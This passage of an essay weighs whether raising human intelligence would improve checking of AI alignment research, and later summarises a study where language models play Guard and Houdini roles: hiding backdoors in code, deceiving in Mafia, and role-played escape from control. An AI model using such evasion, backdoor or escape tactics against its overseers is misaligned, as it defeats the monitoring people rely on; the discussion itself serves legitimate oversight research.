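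These findings weaken one objection to enhancement, that everyone above a certain level is clever enough. They are much weaker evidence about checking, because doctorates and patents reward people for producing work, and a person can produce a lot without being good at finding faults in it. Careers also depend on what people want to do. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) found that differences in ability within the top 1% still predicted achievement decades later. The balance between a person's mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities also predicted it, and interests and preferences about how to live mattered too.

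High ability also does not guarantee a patent. More than nine in ten of the people in Makel's group had none at 40, though most had probably never tried to get one. Even if we knew how many of them were wrong about their own best ideas, we would learn only about people with IQs of around 160, well below the seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen wants.

### New problems and faster learning

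The shallow slope may understate how much intelligence would help in alignment research. General ability seems to matter more when people know little about a subject, as it did for the schoolchildren who read about robots. Alignment is a young field, and even its senior researchers would be beginners at checking a new theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

The type of error matters too. In the code-review experiment, working memory was related only to finding delocalised defects, and its estimated effect corresponds to a slope of about 0.26 in the model above, slightly more than the steeper of the two slopes. Flaws in long conceptual arguments are often delocalised, for example when sections 2 and 9 use the same word in different senses. But the estimate was probably too high, and working memory is not the same as IQ.

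More intelligent people also learn faster, and studies that compare equally knowledgeable people leave out this benefit. In the earlier illustration of mediation, ability had a direct effect of 0.1 and a total effect of 0.38, including its effect on knowledge. Those values are close to the correlations implied by the two slopes. The shallow slope is therefore a reasonable guess for someone who has only just become more intelligent, and the steep slope is a reasonable guess for someone who has since had years to learn the field. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites research in which gifted children gained more from practice than others did, but a remark in a paper on attention is weak support for a claim about adult researchers.

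A checker who learns faster also needs feedback to learn from. In number-go-up research and normal science, an enhanced checker could find out within days or months which of her judgements had been wrong. In conceptual research she might never find out, and she would also absorb the field's mistaken assumptions faster. The steep slope is therefore most plausible for the kinds of alignment research that people can already check fairly well.

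### Contests between AI systems of unequal ability

Researchers have modelled a related question, how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games. One model, the Guard, tried to maintain control, and the other, the Houdini, tried to evade it. Each model received separate ratings in the two roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

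p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used the Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of general ability.

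| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 general points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the hidden enemy in a group | Helps Guards more than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Helps Houdinis much more than Guards | 10.0% |
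| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks. The estimates allow for supervision in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only about 51% of the time.

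Backdoor Code is the game most like checking someone else's work, and more able Guards were only slightly better at it. More able Houdinis won more often, but mainly because more of their hidden code worked. When only working backdoors counted, those from more able Houdinis were no harder to detect. In Debate, more able judges generally did better, although ability made almost no difference on one of the four question sets. Debate judges had an opponent to point out the faults in each claim, as Leike's assistants would, whereas Guards in Backdoor Code had to find the faults themselves.

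There is no way to convert 400 Elo points into standard deviations of IQ, because no people played the games and so nothing links a model's rating to a human score. The scales also measure different things, since IQ shows where someone stands among other people and an Elo difference shows how often one player beats another. Higher-rated language models usually know more and reason better, so their ratings mix the intelligence and domain knowledge that a comparison of human checkers tries to separate. Engels and colleagues also note that their general ratings partly reflect what voters like, that they had to prompt the models to be deceptive, and that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

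The shape of the proposed curve may be more useful than the numbers. Below some level of general ability, a player is too weak for extra ability to make a difference. Above that level, performance rises in a straight line until a second level, where it stops rising because the player has mastered the game. All three parts of the curve appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

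In effect, Yudkowsky and Soares place today's researchers near the bottom of such a curve for judging solutions to alignment. If they are right, we would expect a shallow slope among existing referees, and we could infer little from it about people with much higher ability. But the slope would also be shallow if ability contributed only a little at every level. Measurements of people on the flat part of the curve can't show whether the rise begins at an IQ of 170, at 250 or not at all.
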